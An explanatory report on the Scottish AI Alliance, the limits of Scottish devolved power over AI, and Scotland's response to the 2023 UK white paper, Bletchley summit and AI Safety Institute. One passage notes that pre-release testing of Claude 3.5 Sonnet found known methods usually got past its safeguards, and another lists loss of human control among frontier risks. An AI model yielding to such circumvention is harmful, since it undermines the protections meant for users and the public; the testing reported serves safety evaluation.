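# The Scottish AI Alliance and Scotland's place in UK AI governance

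## What was the Scottish AI Alliance, and what was it for?

Scotland has had its own strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2021, but the UK Parliament holds most of the powers needed to regulate the technology. The Scottish AI Alliance delivered that strategy. It was a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, Scotland's publicly funded innovation centre for data and AI, and it lasted until March 2026. It ran courses and conferences, wrote guidance for businesses, worked with schoolchildren and advised ministers. It had no legal powers, so it could not make rules, inspect AI systems or fine companies, and its guidance was voluntary.

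The Scotland Act 1998 created the Scottish Parliament and divided powers between it and the UK Parliament. Schedule 5 lists the reserved matters, on which only the UK Parliament may legislate. All other subjects, including health services, school education and policing, are devolved, which means the Scottish Parliament may legislate on them. Copyright and other intellectual property are reserved, as Richard Lochhead (2026), then Scotland's business minister, noted in a letter to a Scottish Parliament committee that had raised the effect of AI on artists. Because AI is used in hospitals and classrooms and also gives rise to copyright disputes, it involves both devolved and reserved matters.

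### The 2021 strategy

The Scottish Government committed to an AI strategy in its Programme for Government for 2019–20, a yearly statement of plans that the Scottish AI Alliance's *AI Independent Review* (2024) refers to. It then consulted the public, industry, public bodies and universities, and published its five-year *Artificial intelligence strategy* in March 2021. The strategy's vision was that Scotland would "become a leader in the development and use of trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI".

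Ministers relied on two international texts to define those adjectives. One was the OECD AI Principles, which the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. Under the five principles, as the Scottish Government summarised them, AI should benefit people and the planet. It should be designed to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary. People should be able to understand and challenge what an AI system produces. Systems should work securely and safely throughout their lifetimes, and the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate them should be accountable for how those systems work.

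The other text was guidance on AI for children from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. It has nine requirements, including protecting children's data, treating children fairly and explaining to them how AI affects them. The choice fitted Scotland's wider plan to write the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child into its own law, which it did through a 2024 Act.

The first of the strategy's three tracks was to set up the Alliance. The others were to build foundations such as skills and data, and to make Scotland an "AI powerhouse". Ministers knew they could not do all of this by law. Within a year they meant to work out which regulatory and financial levers Scotland had, and where it would have to influence other governments instead. They also raised the possibility of an advocacy and recourse service for the public from the second year, "if appropriate". This might have given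 people somewhere to complain about an AI system, but the Alliance's final report does not list such a service among its achievements.

### Leadership, staff and money

On paper the Alliance was "an open-to-all stakeholder group" with four circles. A Leadership Circle would oversee the work, a Delivery Circle would carry it out, a Community Circle would bring in anyone with an interest in AI, and a Support Circle of government and Data Lab staff would handle administration. The Scottish Government appointed the chair. The Leadership Circle reported directly to ministers, who remained accountable for the strategy and reported on it to the Scottish Parliament.

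According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Leadership team appointed to help harness Scotland's tech potential* (2021), the leadership first met on 7 June 2021. This was within the 100 days that the strategy allowed for setting up the Alliance. Its first chair, Gillian Docherty, was also chief executive of The Data Lab, one of the partners in the Alliance. Catriona Campbell, a technology entrepreneur, took over in 2023. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, quoted the Scottish Government's chief data officer, Tom Wilkinson, as saying that "our Minister" had appointed her.

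In practice a small staff did the work, while the Leadership Group, as the circle became known, gave guidance and helped to set priorities in a non-executive role. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Leadership Group* page lists Lochhead and Wilkinson among the members up to April 2024, alongside people from business and the chief data officer of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The group therefore included a minister, although its job was to report to ministers. A smaller Governance Group followed, and the Scottish AI Alliance's *SAIA Announce New Governance Group* names five members from outside government, including a lawyer, a lecturer at the University of Glasgow and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Wilkinson and the head of The Data Lab were the two officers responsible for the Alliance.

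The executive team was based at The Data Lab, part of the University of Edinburgh, and worked with civil servants from the Scottish Government's AI policy team. In her outgoing foreword to the Scottish AI Alliance's *State of AI report*, Docherty thanked many volunteers but credited these two teams with "the lion's share of the work". Both teams were small. The Alliance's report on its whole five years, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), lists nine people at The Data Lab and five in government, past and present.

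Public money paid for most of this through the two partners, but the five-year report contains no budget. A few projects drew on other funds. For example, a festival on AI and the arts in Glasgow in June 2025 used money left over from Creative Informatics, a University of Edinburgh programme with UK Government funding. In 2025 the Scottish Government also put nearly £1 million into helping small firms adopt AI, and the Alliance was one of several bodies that delivered the help.

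Ministers chose the Alliance's chair and its staff included civil servants, so it was poorly placed to act as an outside critic of the Scottish Government. But its views were not government policy. For instance, members of the Leadership Group carried out an independent review of the strategy in 2023–24, and ministers were free to accept or ignore its recommendations.

### What the Alliance did

The Scottish AI Alliance put most of its effort into talking to people. By its own count, it took part in more than 300 speaking engagements and made 46 podcast episodes, with an estimated 30,000 downloads. Three national summits between 2022 and 2024 drew more than 1,000 people, and four regional ones, in Aberdeen, Dundee, Glasgow and Inverness, drew more than 400. These figures measure activity, not whether anyone came away knowing more. The Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025) reports that 60% of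 attendees in Dundee and 50% in Glasgow felt more certain about AI and its impact on society after the summit. This is weak evidence of learning, because it records only how people felt on leaving an event they had chosen to attend.

Its best-known product was Living with AI, a free online course for people with no technical background, launched in September 2023 and relaunched in March 2025. The Alliance says that more than 17,000 learners "have access" to the course through 17 partner organisations, such as colleges and public bodies, and that 34% of learners complete it, against an industry average of 13%. The first figure can include people who never opened the course, because an employer that hosts it gives all its staff access. Yet The Data Lab's *Scottish AI Alliance* (2026), a summary from April, says the course "has reached over 16,000 learners", which makes it sound as if they all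 used it.

Far fewer people took the course directly. In its 2025 report, the Scottish AI Alliance counted just over 1,500 individual learners, with the same completion rate of 34%. If the rate applies to all of them, about 500 people had finished by then. More will have finished since, some through the partner organisations, but the five-year report has no total for completions.

Over three years, the Alliance worked with more than 140 children in the last three years of primary school, in partnership with the Children's Parliament (a Scottish children's rights charity) and The Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI). The children learned how AI works, discussed bias, safety and AI in education, and drew up twelve "calls to action" for the adults who make decisions. They presented their findings at the 2023 and 2024 summits. A separate national survey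 gathered the views of more than 1,200 children on AI in education.

The project also produced a teaching pack. The Scottish AI Alliance says more than 120,000 children "have benefited" from it, while The Data Lab says "up to 120,000 children". Both figures concern the spread of classroom materials, and it is unclear what a child had to do to count as a beneficiary. The figure of about 140 children who took part in person is more reliable.

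For businesses, the Alliance published the Scottish AI Playbook, a guide for organisations starting to use AI. It relaunched the guide in October 2024 after finding that small firms did not know where to get help. The website had more than 15,000 visits, and the main guide had been downloaded 642 times by the time of the 2025 report. The Alliance told firms that not adopting AI could be "a perfectly valid business decision", which was unusual advice from a body that the government had set up to make Scotland a leader in AI.

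Besides the independent review, the Alliance advised ministers through a task force of about 250 public-sector staff and two People's Panels, held in 2025, in which members of the public learned about AI and debated its use. One panel dealt with climate, and the other, run jointly with the government directorate for digital health, dealt with health and care. Wilkinson wrote in the five-year report that the panels and the work with children had "directly influenced policy", but the report does not identify a decision that changed because of them. The clearest policy result is the Scottish AI Register, a public list of AI systems in the public sector. Lochhead credited the Alliance's support when he wrote about Scotland's decision to make the register mandatory.

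The Scottish AI Alliance was cautious in describing its influence. In 2025 it wrote that its engagement work had made people better able to influence decisions on AI "when there's political will to make that possible".

### The end of the Alliance and the start of AI Scotland

The Alliance closed in March 2026, when the strategy it existed to deliver ended. The Data Lab's closure page, *The Scottish AI Alliance*, describes a transfer of activity to a new national strategy. The farewell in the five-year report is mildly critical of the change, even though one of its two signatories, Jeremy Darot, was the Scottish Government's head of AI and data science. He and Steph Wright, who headed the Alliance at The Data Lab, wrote that a "values-led mission" had become a programme concerned with adoption, scale and economic potential. They called this "not a rejection of ethics, but a reordering of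 priorities", and added that when people speak of growth, they should ask "for whom?"

Ministers launched the new strategy in Edinburgh on 20 March 2026. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* makes AI Scotland responsible for delivery. AI Scotland is a national programme that the government leads with The Data Lab, the technology trade body ScotlandIS and the public enterprise agencies, which support business. Like the Alliance, it is not a regulator. The strategy keeps the OECD principles, and its chapter on regulation commits ministers to pressing the UK Government to give them legal force. Its stated purpose, however, is now to use AI to "drive responsible and inclusive growth".

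The name AI Scotland was already in use in 2025 for the scheme to help small firms adopt AI. By the time of the launch, more than 500 firms had engaged with that scheme, and over 160 of them had received hands-on help, mentoring or funding. In August 2026 the government announced £1.8 million for a second year. The Scottish Government's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* puts the number of businesses helped in the first year at more than 1,000, about twice the March figure. Both numbers count firms that took part and don't measure what those firms gained.

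The political leadership has changed more than the programme has. Lochhead and the deputy first minister, Kate Forbes, launched the strategy shortly before both stood down at the 2026 Scottish election. Ben Macpherson, the new minister for innovation and technology, announced the August funding and resigned later that month. The first minister named Alyn Smith as Macpherson's successor on 2 September (Scottish Government, *Alyn Smith joins Government*, 2026).

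Two decisions about AI Scotland remain open. The first concerns an independent Expert Advisory Board, which the Scottish Government promised to establish by 2027. The board is to evaluate AI Scotland's activities and advise on future programmes. Its members are to include business leaders, technical experts and "AI champions" for particular industries and regions. The government appears not to have announced any appointments as of early December 2026.

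The delay matters because the board is also supposed to advise on AI Scotland's long-term structure. Lochhead told the parliamentary committee that the government would publish a business case on this by March 2027, and that he expected it to cover funding, including multi-year funding. The options include a non-profit company and a cluster management organisation, which coordinates the firms and researchers in one industry, as FinTech Scotland does for financial technology. No board members have been announced, and if the government keeps to its date, the board has less than four months to help choose a structure.

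## Which parts of AI can Scotland regulate?

Scotland can regulate how its own public services use AI, but it has little power over the AI that companies build and sell. Whether it can pass a particular law depends on the law's policy field and purpose, not on the technology involved.

The Scotland Act 1998 lists only what is reserved to the UK Parliament. McKay (2026) calls this a "reserved powers" model in *How devolution works*, a briefing from the Scottish Parliament's research service. A technology is therefore devolved unless it falls under one of the entries in Schedule 5, even if nobody had it in mind in 1998. The entries include general reservations, such as defence and foreign affairs, and specific ones under eleven heads, from financial matters to the media. Artificial intelligence is not listed, but several entries cover fields in which most commercial AI operates.

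### The tests in section 29

Section 29, in the Act's *Part I The Scottish Parliament*, sets the limits of legislative competence. A provision of a Scottish Act is "not law" if it:

- would form part of the law of a place other than Scotland;
- relates to reserved matters;
- breaches Schedule 4, which protects certain statutes from change;
- is incompatible with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights; or
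- would remove the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, as head of the prosecution system.

The territorial limit alone stops the Scottish Parliament from telling a developer in London or California how to train a model there.

Most disputes are about whether a provision "relates to" a reserved matter. Under section 29(3), a court decides this by looking at the provision's purpose, taking into account its effect in all the circumstances, among other things. The UK Supreme Court applied this test in 2012 to Imperial Tobacco's challenge to a Scottish Act that banned cigarette vending machines and tobacco displays in shops. The company argued that the bans related to consumer sales and product safety, both of which are reserved.

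The court disagreed. UKSC Blog's *The emergence of a devolution jurisprudence* explains that the bans were meant to reduce tobacco sales on public health grounds, and that the court saw no connection with consumer protection. Lord Hope, one of the judges, also found that the bans had "nothing to do with the standards of safety" for making and selling tobacco, as quoted in The Herald's *Scotland's smoking sales ban legal, Supreme Court rules*. Yet the consumer reservation is wide, according to The National Archives' summary of the case, and covers all regulation of sales to consumers within the field of consumer protection.

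By the same reasoning, a Scottish law that banned AI marking in state school exams would probably be valid. Software firms would lose some sales, but the law's purpose would be educational. A law requiring safety tests before any firm could sell a chatbot to the public would probably fail, because its purpose would be to protect consumers.

A law can fall outside the Scottish Parliament's powers even if it is presented as dealing with a devolved matter. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Parliament could not legislate for an independence referendum, even an advisory one. According to The Student Lawyer, a legal education site, the court required more than a "loose or consequential" connection with a reserved matter, but it considered a law's political effects as well as its legal ones.

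Under section 29(4), a change to how Scots private law (such as contract and negligence) or Scots criminal law applies to reserved matters counts as reserved, unless its purpose is to make the law apply consistently to reserved and devolved matters. A general reform of negligence could therefore cover AI products, but a negligence rule for AI products alone would be much harder to defend.

### The fields that matter for AI

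The table sets out the entries in Schedule 5 to the *Scotland Act 1998* that bear most directly on AI.

| Field | Entry | What is reserved | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | A3 | Banking, investment and insurance | Bank holidays |
| Data protection | B2 | The subject matter of the Data Protection Act 1998 and the 1995 EU directive | None |
| Intellectual property | C4 | All intellectual property | Plant varieties |
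| Consumer protection | C7 | Sales to consumers, misleading advertising, and the safety of services and liability for them | Public consumer advice and advocacy; food safety |
| Product safety | C8 | Product safety, liability and labelling, and technical standards that came from EU law | Public consumer advice and advocacy; food and farm products |
| Telecommunications | C10 | Telecommunications, internet services and encryption | Police powers to interfere with property |
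| Employment | H1 | Employment rights and duties, and industrial relations | Agricultural wages |
| Equality | L2 | Equal opportunities | Encouraging equality; extra duties on Scottish public bodies |

Some of these exceptions hardly matter for AI, but the equality exception does. The Scottish Parliament cannot amend the Equality Act 2010, the main UK law against discrimination, but it can add to the Act's requirements for Scottish public bodies carrying out devolved functions. For example, it could require them to test an AI system for bias before using it on the public.

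The data protection entry gives Scotland less room to legislate. Where Schedule 5 reserves the "subject-matter" of a statute, it normally means the subject matter as it stood when devolution took effect in July 1999. The Data Protection Act 1998 already gave people rights over decisions taken solely by automated means, so a Scottish law on automated decisions in general would fall within the reservation.

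Other reservations in Schedule 5 affect particular uses of AI. National security is reserved, as is most road traffic law, which limits what Scotland can do about self-driving cars. International relations are reserved too, so Scottish ministers could not sign an AI treaty themselves, but they could help put one into effect in devolved services because implementing international obligations is not reserved. Schedule 5 also leaves them free to give businesses financial help for economic development, so they can pay small firms to adopt AI.

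### An illustration: an AI tool that reads scans

Suppose a health board in NHS Scotland wants software that looks for signs of cancer in scans. Such software exists, and the Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* mentions Mia, an AI tool for diagnosing breast cancer, as an example of AI in the public sector.

The health service is devolved, so the board and Scottish ministers decide whether to buy the tool, how much to spend and what to demand in the contract. Scotland also has its own public procurement rules. The UK Parliament keeps control of price regulation for medical supplies.

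**Clinical use.** NHS Scotland decides where the software fits into care. It can require a radiologist to check every result, or limit the software to sorting scans by urgency. Schedule 5 to the *Scotland Act 1998* reserves the regulation of doctors and most other established health professions to the UK Parliament, so a radiologist who relies carelessly on the software would answer to a UK professional regulator.

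**Device safety.** Software intended for diagnosis is generally a medical device, and product safety is reserved to the UK Parliament. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a UK body, enforces the rules for putting devices on the market. NHS Scotland can refuse a tool that meets these rules, but it cannot exempt one that fails them.

UK data protection law governs the use of identifiable patient scans, and a UK regulator enforces it. Scottish bodies still control access to patient records. An NHS Scotland panel considers many requests to use patient data and can turn down a project that data protection law would allow.

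An AI tool used by a health board might discriminate by missing more cancers in one ethnic group than in another. The Equality Act 2010 would apply to this across Great Britain, but Scottish regulations already require public bodies such as health boards to assess how new policies affect equality. The Scottish Parliament could also require the board to publish the tool's error rates for different groups.

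**Liability.** A patient whose cancer the tool missed could sue the health board for negligence under Scots private law, which is largely devolved. A claim against the manufacturer for a defective product would come under reserved law. Lawyers disagree about whether software on its own counts as a "product" for this purpose, and the Scottish Parliament could not settle this by itself.

### Further limits on devolved power

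The UK Parliament can still legislate for Scotland on devolved subjects. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted this power broadly when it considered a Scottish bill on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. According to an academic report that McKay quotes, the ruling means that the Scottish Parliament can amend or repeal UK laws in devolved areas, but cannot make their meaning or effect conditional on decisions by Scottish ministers or the courts. The Scottish Parliament had to narrow the bill before it could become the 2024 Act. A Scottish law requiring all public bodies to use AI in line with certain principles could face the same problem where those bodies act under UK statutes.

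Under section 35, a UK minister can also veto a Scottish bill that is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. One ground for doing so is that the bill changes the law as it applies to reserved matters and the minister has reasonable grounds to expect harm to how that law works. By May 2026 UK ministers had used this power once, in 2023, against a bill on gender recognition.

#### Legislative consent

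The Scotland Act recognises the convention that the UK Parliament "will not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that the courts cannot enforce this convention, so it is only a political constraint.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 shows how legislative consent works when the UK and Scottish governments mostly agree. The UK Government introduced the bill in October 2024. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Legislative consent memorandum*, the provisions needing consent came, with some changes, from an earlier data bill. The Scottish Parliament had agreed to those provisions in May 2024, but the earlier bill fell when a general election was called.

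The governments disagreed over one provision, clause 45(3), which allowed public bodies to share personal information with companies that verify people's identities online. According to a Scottish Parliament paper, the Scottish Government argued that this clause also needed consent because it would override limits on disclosure in devolved laws, and recommended giving that consent. Lochhead's motion included the clause (*Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025), and the Scottish Parliament agreed to the motion on 1 April 2025, according to UK Parliament's *UK Public Bills Legislative consent granted*.

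The motion covered only part of the bill. Many of the clauses it listed dealt with schemes for sharing customer and business data. Because data protection is reserved, it did not list the clause that relaxed the limits on automated decisions, which was probably the most important one for AI. Scotland therefore had no say over that change under the convention, even though it affects people in Scotland.

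#### The UK Internal Market Act

In 2020 the Scottish Parliament refused consent to the UK Internal Market Bill, and the UK Parliament passed it anyway. The Act added the regulation of harmful subsidies to the reserved matters in Schedule 5 of the Scotland Act 1998. The UK Parliament could reserve AI in the same way.

The Act's market access rules can weaken a Scottish law without making it invalid. Under "mutual recognition", goods that can lawfully be sold in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others, even if they do not meet local product requirements. "Non-discrimination" stops one part of the UK from putting goods from another at a disadvantage. Similar rules apply to many services, so a firm with permission to provide a service in England may not need separate permission in Scotland.

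A Scottish standard for AI learning devices, set on educational grounds, might pass the section 29 tests but still bind only devices made in Scotland or imported directly into it. Devices from England could still be sold in Scotland without meeting it. These rules come from the Internal Market Act, which the Scottish Parliament cannot change because Schedule 4 protects it. UK ministers can make exclusions, but they don't always grant the ones Scotland wants. In 2023 they excluded cans and plastic bottles for Scotland's planned deposit return scheme but refused to exclude glass, and the Scottish Government then postponed the scheme.

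These rules matter much less when a public body is choosing what to use itself, because a health board, for example, can decline to buy an AI tool without banning anyone from selling it.

### Police biometrics and the AI Register

The clearest example of devolved law that applies to AI is in policing. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created an independent commissioner to oversee how the police collect, keep, use and destroy biometric data, such as fingerprints, DNA and images of faces. Facial recognition software depends on such data. The Act covers Police Scotland, the Scottish Police Authority (which oversees the force) and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner (which investigates serious incidents involving the police).

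The commissioner wrote a code of practice, which took effect in November 2022 with the Scottish Parliament's approval. A breach of the code does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue, but the commissioner can investigate, publish a report and issue a compliance notice. If a body ignores the notice, the commissioner can take it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

Although the code deals with personal data, the Act's purpose is to set standards for policing, and it works alongside UK data protection law. As passed, the Act did not cover the British Transport Police, who patrol Scotland's railways, or any use of biometrics outside policing and criminal justice. When North Ayrshire Council introduced facial recognition in school canteens in 2021, the UK Information Commissioner took up the case.

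The Scottish AI Register covers many more kinds of AI but has weaker backing. It began as a voluntary list. The Scottish Government later announced that registration would become mandatory and promised that the Register would record every public sector project using AI. It planned to start with its own departments and extend the requirement to the wider public sector in phases.

By December 2025 ministers had "mandated" use of the Register, according to Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. The reply says the requirement applies to the government and "other public sector organisations", but adds that work to expand the Register's use was still going on. Open Government Partnership's *Create a public AI register for Scotland*, a commitment published by an international body that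 promotes transparent government, sets a similarly limited goal, with core government and its agencies all using the Register and work to bring in the wider sector "well underway". Some council, health board and police systems may therefore not yet be listed.

The requester asked for a list of the AI systems in use. The Scottish Government referred them to the Register, gave no total and said that no other central list existed. An exact count of the Register's entries would not show how many systems were missing. The reply also implies that centrally delivered AI may not need an entry, which seems to conflict with the promise to record every project.

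"Mandatory" appears to mean that ministers have told public bodies to register. No Act of the Scottish Parliament seems to require registration, and the government's reply mentions no penalty for not registering. Ministers have direct authority over their own departments, but a council that didn't register a system would face no obvious legal consequence.

The weakness of the Register is mainly a political choice, because the Scottish Parliament could probably fix it by law. Schedule 5 leaves the Parliament in charge of public access to information held by most Scottish public bodies, and it has used that power to pass a freedom of information law, which an independent commissioner enforces. A law requiring those bodies to publish details of their AI systems would be a modest extension.

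### Is AI law wholly outside Holyrood's powers?

AI is not a reserved matter under the Scotland Act, so the Scottish Parliament can pass laws that affect its use and give an independent official powers to enforce them, as the Biometrics Commissioner shows. People often claim that AI law lies wholly outside the Parliament's powers, and a UK minister said in 2023 that AI was not devolved, but these are wrong as descriptions of the Act.

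Scotland has limited power to regulate the AI industry. A general Scottish law on how companies develop frontier AI, use personal data for training or sell chatbots would run into several matters reserved to the UK Parliament, as well as the bar on the Scottish Parliament legislating for places outside Scotland. Scotland could set conditions when its public bodies buy from those companies, but a supplier could avoid them by not bidding.

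The Scottish Parliament has a good deal of unused power over AI. It could require human review of AI decisions in devolved services, set rules for AI in schools or give the Register legal force. Ministers have promised to review AI regulation in devolved areas, but they could begin on any of these measures without new powers from the UK Parliament.

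## How did Scotland respond to the 2023 white paper, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute?

The Scottish Government worried that the UK's 2023 white paper was too weak and asked for a meeting of the UK's four governments to discuss AI. That meeting does not seem to have taken place. Ministers also asked for a place at the Bletchley summit on AI safety but did not get one. They had asked the Scottish AI Alliance for advice, and it recommended no new regulation.

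### The white paper

The UK Government published its plans on 29 March 2023. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers proposed non-statutory regulation, in which existing regulators would apply a set of principles to AI without a new Act of Parliament. The five principles were:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
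- fairness;
- accountability and governance; and
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could both promote technical standards for finding and reducing bias in AI that scores applicants for credit or jobs. The approach focused on how people use AI, because a chatbot that summarises articles carries different risks from one that gives medical advice.

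Central government would monitor risks across the economy, check whether the system was working and help regulators to act consistently. Ministers argued that strict legal requirements could hold back innovation. They expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without it. Some respondents to an earlier consultation had warned that a non-statutory approach would be unenforceable.

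Scotland had little reason to object to the white paper's principles. UK ministers had adapted them from the OECD AI Principles, which Scotland's 2021 strategy also uses. The UK version does not name human rights, because ministers expected regulators to follow existing law anyway. The two governments differed mainly over whether principles without legal force were enough.

The white paper covers devolution in two paragraphs. The UK Government wrote that its framework applied to the whole UK, and that AI affects policy areas "some of which are reserved and some of which are devolved". The framework would not change the division of responsibilities and would rely on reserved laws, such as the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010. The government also promised to convene the devolved administrations to hear their views on the central functions and the possible legal duty.

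These paragraphs leave it unclear whether Scotland's own regulators, such as the Biometrics Commissioner, should apply the principles. That mattered little while the principles were voluntary, but a legal duty would have had to specify whether it covered these regulators. Extending it to devolved regulators would probably have required legislative consent.

The consultation drew 409 responses, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023). Ministers replied in February 2024 with the department's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which kept the approach. They had begun to build the central function, offered £10 million to improve regulators' expertise in AI, and asked some regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024.

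The main change concerned frontier AI. Ministers now made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, and accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. They set no date for a law and had not passed one when they lost the general election in July 2024.

### The call for a four-nations meeting

Lochhead, the Scottish minister responsible for AI, wrote to Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the white paper was published. He mentioned this letter in a later one but did not describe its contents. Neither the text of the April letter nor any formal response to the consultation from the Scottish Government or the Alliance has been found. The Alliance's January 2024 account of the consultation mentions no submission by either body.

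Lochhead stated the objection in a speech to the Scottish Parliament on 1 June, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive artificial intelligence* (Lochhead, 2023). He said ministers were "a bit concerned" that "hands-off, non-statutory regulation" would not meet Scotland's needs. He added that it seemed out of line with what other countries were doing. The criticism was mild, and he did not say which needs the white paper would fail to meet or what law he wanted instead.

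Lochhead told the Scottish Parliament that the UK Government held most of the regulatory powers. His list of reserved fields was broadly right, but it included human rights, which are not reserved as a subject. The Scottish Parliament cannot amend the Human Rights Act 1998, but it can pass laws to protect rights in devolved fields.

He therefore called for a summit of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Scotland's police biometrics watchdog, wrote to support the idea the next day (*Commissioner supports call for four nations summit on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

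The request became more urgent on 8 June, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI. In a letter published on 18 June, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Lochhead asked for the four governments to meet before the summit. He offered to host them in Edinburgh or travel elsewhere. The letter went to Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan. Lochhead wrote that his Welsh and Northern Irish counterparts were keen to take part, although Northern Ireland had no ministers at the time because its power-sharing government had collapsed.

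A UK Government spokesperson neither accepted nor refused the meeting, telling The Herald that the government was "already working extensively with devolved administrations". The claim had some basis, since representatives of the devolved administrations had taken part in the UK's 2022 consultation. But the government had promised in the white paper to convene them again, and the spokesperson did not say whether it had done so.

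In the same article, Lochhead said the UK Government seemed to be moving away from its hands-off position. He wanted "appropriate regulation at UK level", with the four governments considering what it would mean for each of them. He did not ask for more powers for the Scottish Parliament in either the speech or the letter.

In January 2024, the Alliance's review still listed the four-nations summit among the Scottish Government's requests, which suggests it had not taken place. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, argues that tensions between Westminster and the devolved nations will undermine the UK's governance of AI. The dispute over the meeting supports this only weakly, because it soured relations but there is no evidence that it delayed or changed any rule.

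### The Bletchley summit

The UK Government held the AI Safety Summit, which focused on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to work together on understanding the risks, but the declaration did not require them to pass any laws.

Scotland and the other devolved administrations had asked for a place at the Bletchley summit, according to FutureScot's *Innovation minister laments Scotland’s exclusion from AI Safety Summit*. The UK Government invited none of them. Donelan met Lochhead days before the summit, and he said she had promised to engage closely with the Scottish Government in future. He welcomed the promise and added, "I hope this happens."

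Lochhead also wrote to Donelan, repeating his disappointment and pointing out that Scotland had published an AI strategy before the UK did. He argued that the UK's governments needed to "work as a team" if the country was to stay successful in AI. The Herald reported the letter as the summit opened.

Donelan reported on the summit to the House of Commons on 9 November. Hansard's official record, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), shows that two MPs from the Scottish National Party (SNP), which also governed Scotland, challenged her. Richard Thomson said the UK Government seemed to have taken active steps to exclude the devolved administrations, and asked for an assurance that it would not limit their involvement in future talks.

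Donelan did not give the assurance. She replied that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts, but that "AI is not a devolved matter" and the UK Government had represented the people of Scotland. Later in the debate, Deidre Brock, the MP for Edinburgh North and Leith, told Donelan that she did not "buy" the reasons for leaving out the devolved governments. Donelan repeated that AI was not devolved.

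### The dispute over who is responsible for AI

Donelan's statement contradicted her department's white paper, which she had presented to Parliament seven months earlier. The white paper was right, because AI is not itself a reserved matter.

She could have made a better case for the exclusion by pointing out that international relations are reserved, which entitled the UK Government to speak for Scotland at an international summit. But AI companies and research bodies such as The Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute also attended, so the UK Government could have invited a Scottish minister without weakening its legal position.

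Lochhead was not entirely accurate either. In the letter reported by The Herald, he accepted that AI regulation was a reserved matter, which concedes more than the Scotland Act requires. He also argued that UK regulation would affect "many devolved policy areas" and would probably "force implementation onto Scottish agencies".

The argument about implementation is sound. If the UK Parliament required a person to check important decisions made by AI, Scottish health boards and councils might have to find and train the staff, even though Scottish ministers had no vote on the rule. But the 2023 white paper placed no new legal duties on anyone, so Scottish agencies had little to carry out. That year Lochhead both asked for firmer regulation and warned about its burdens. The two positions are compatible if Scotland has a say in the design of the rules, which he wanted from the four-nations meeting.

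### The AI Safety Institute

The UK Government used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, to test frontier AI models and research their risks. The department's written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), describes those risks as ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

The companies at the summit agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but no law obliged them to. Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition in the Commons debate, asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan did not answer directly. She argued that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next models would come out within six months, so an agreement on testing would be faster.

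In 2024, for example, the institute and its US counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release. They checked whether it could help with biological research, cyber-attacks and software development. They also found that known methods usually got past its safeguards. The institute can use tests like this to warn a developer and the government about a problem, but it has no legal power to stop a release.

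The UK Government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias. This moved the institute further from the concerns Scottish ministers had stated in 2023.

Lochhead had argued in his June speech that warnings about long-term, "hypothetical" risks should not distract governments from existing ones such as discrimination, job losses and election manipulation. He also said that talk of machines thinking for themselves involved "a large dose of fiction". When the summit opened, he told FutureScot that it appeared to have a "narrow focus" on long-term threats and "doomsday scenarios". AI has become far more capable since he made these judgements in 2023.

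The criticism was partly unfair to the summit, where participants also discussed disinformation and inequality. The UK Parliament statement records that they thought governments could deal with frontier risks and existing harms at the same time. But Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, shared Lochhead's view that existing harms needed more attention. In the Commons debate, he called it vital to deal with the "here-and-now risks" and complained that the promised duty on regulators was missing from the King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws.

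The founding statement names AI companies and other countries' institutes as partners but gives no role to the devolved governments. It is unclear whether any Scottish body has gained a formal role since. The closest link in 2023 was a supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which Donelan mentioned when Rodda asked about the institute's access to computing power. The UK Government cancelled that project in 2024 and revived it in 2025. Hosting the machine would not in itself give Scotland a say in which models the institute tests.

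### The Alliance's independent review

In his June speech, Lochhead also commissioned the Alliance to lead an independent review of what Scotland should do to gain the benefits of AI while controlling its risks. He told The Herald that month that he had asked for "some quick advice" on how far governments should regulate AI. The Alliance's initial report, *Advancing AI for Scotland* (2024), came out seven months later and did not answer that question.

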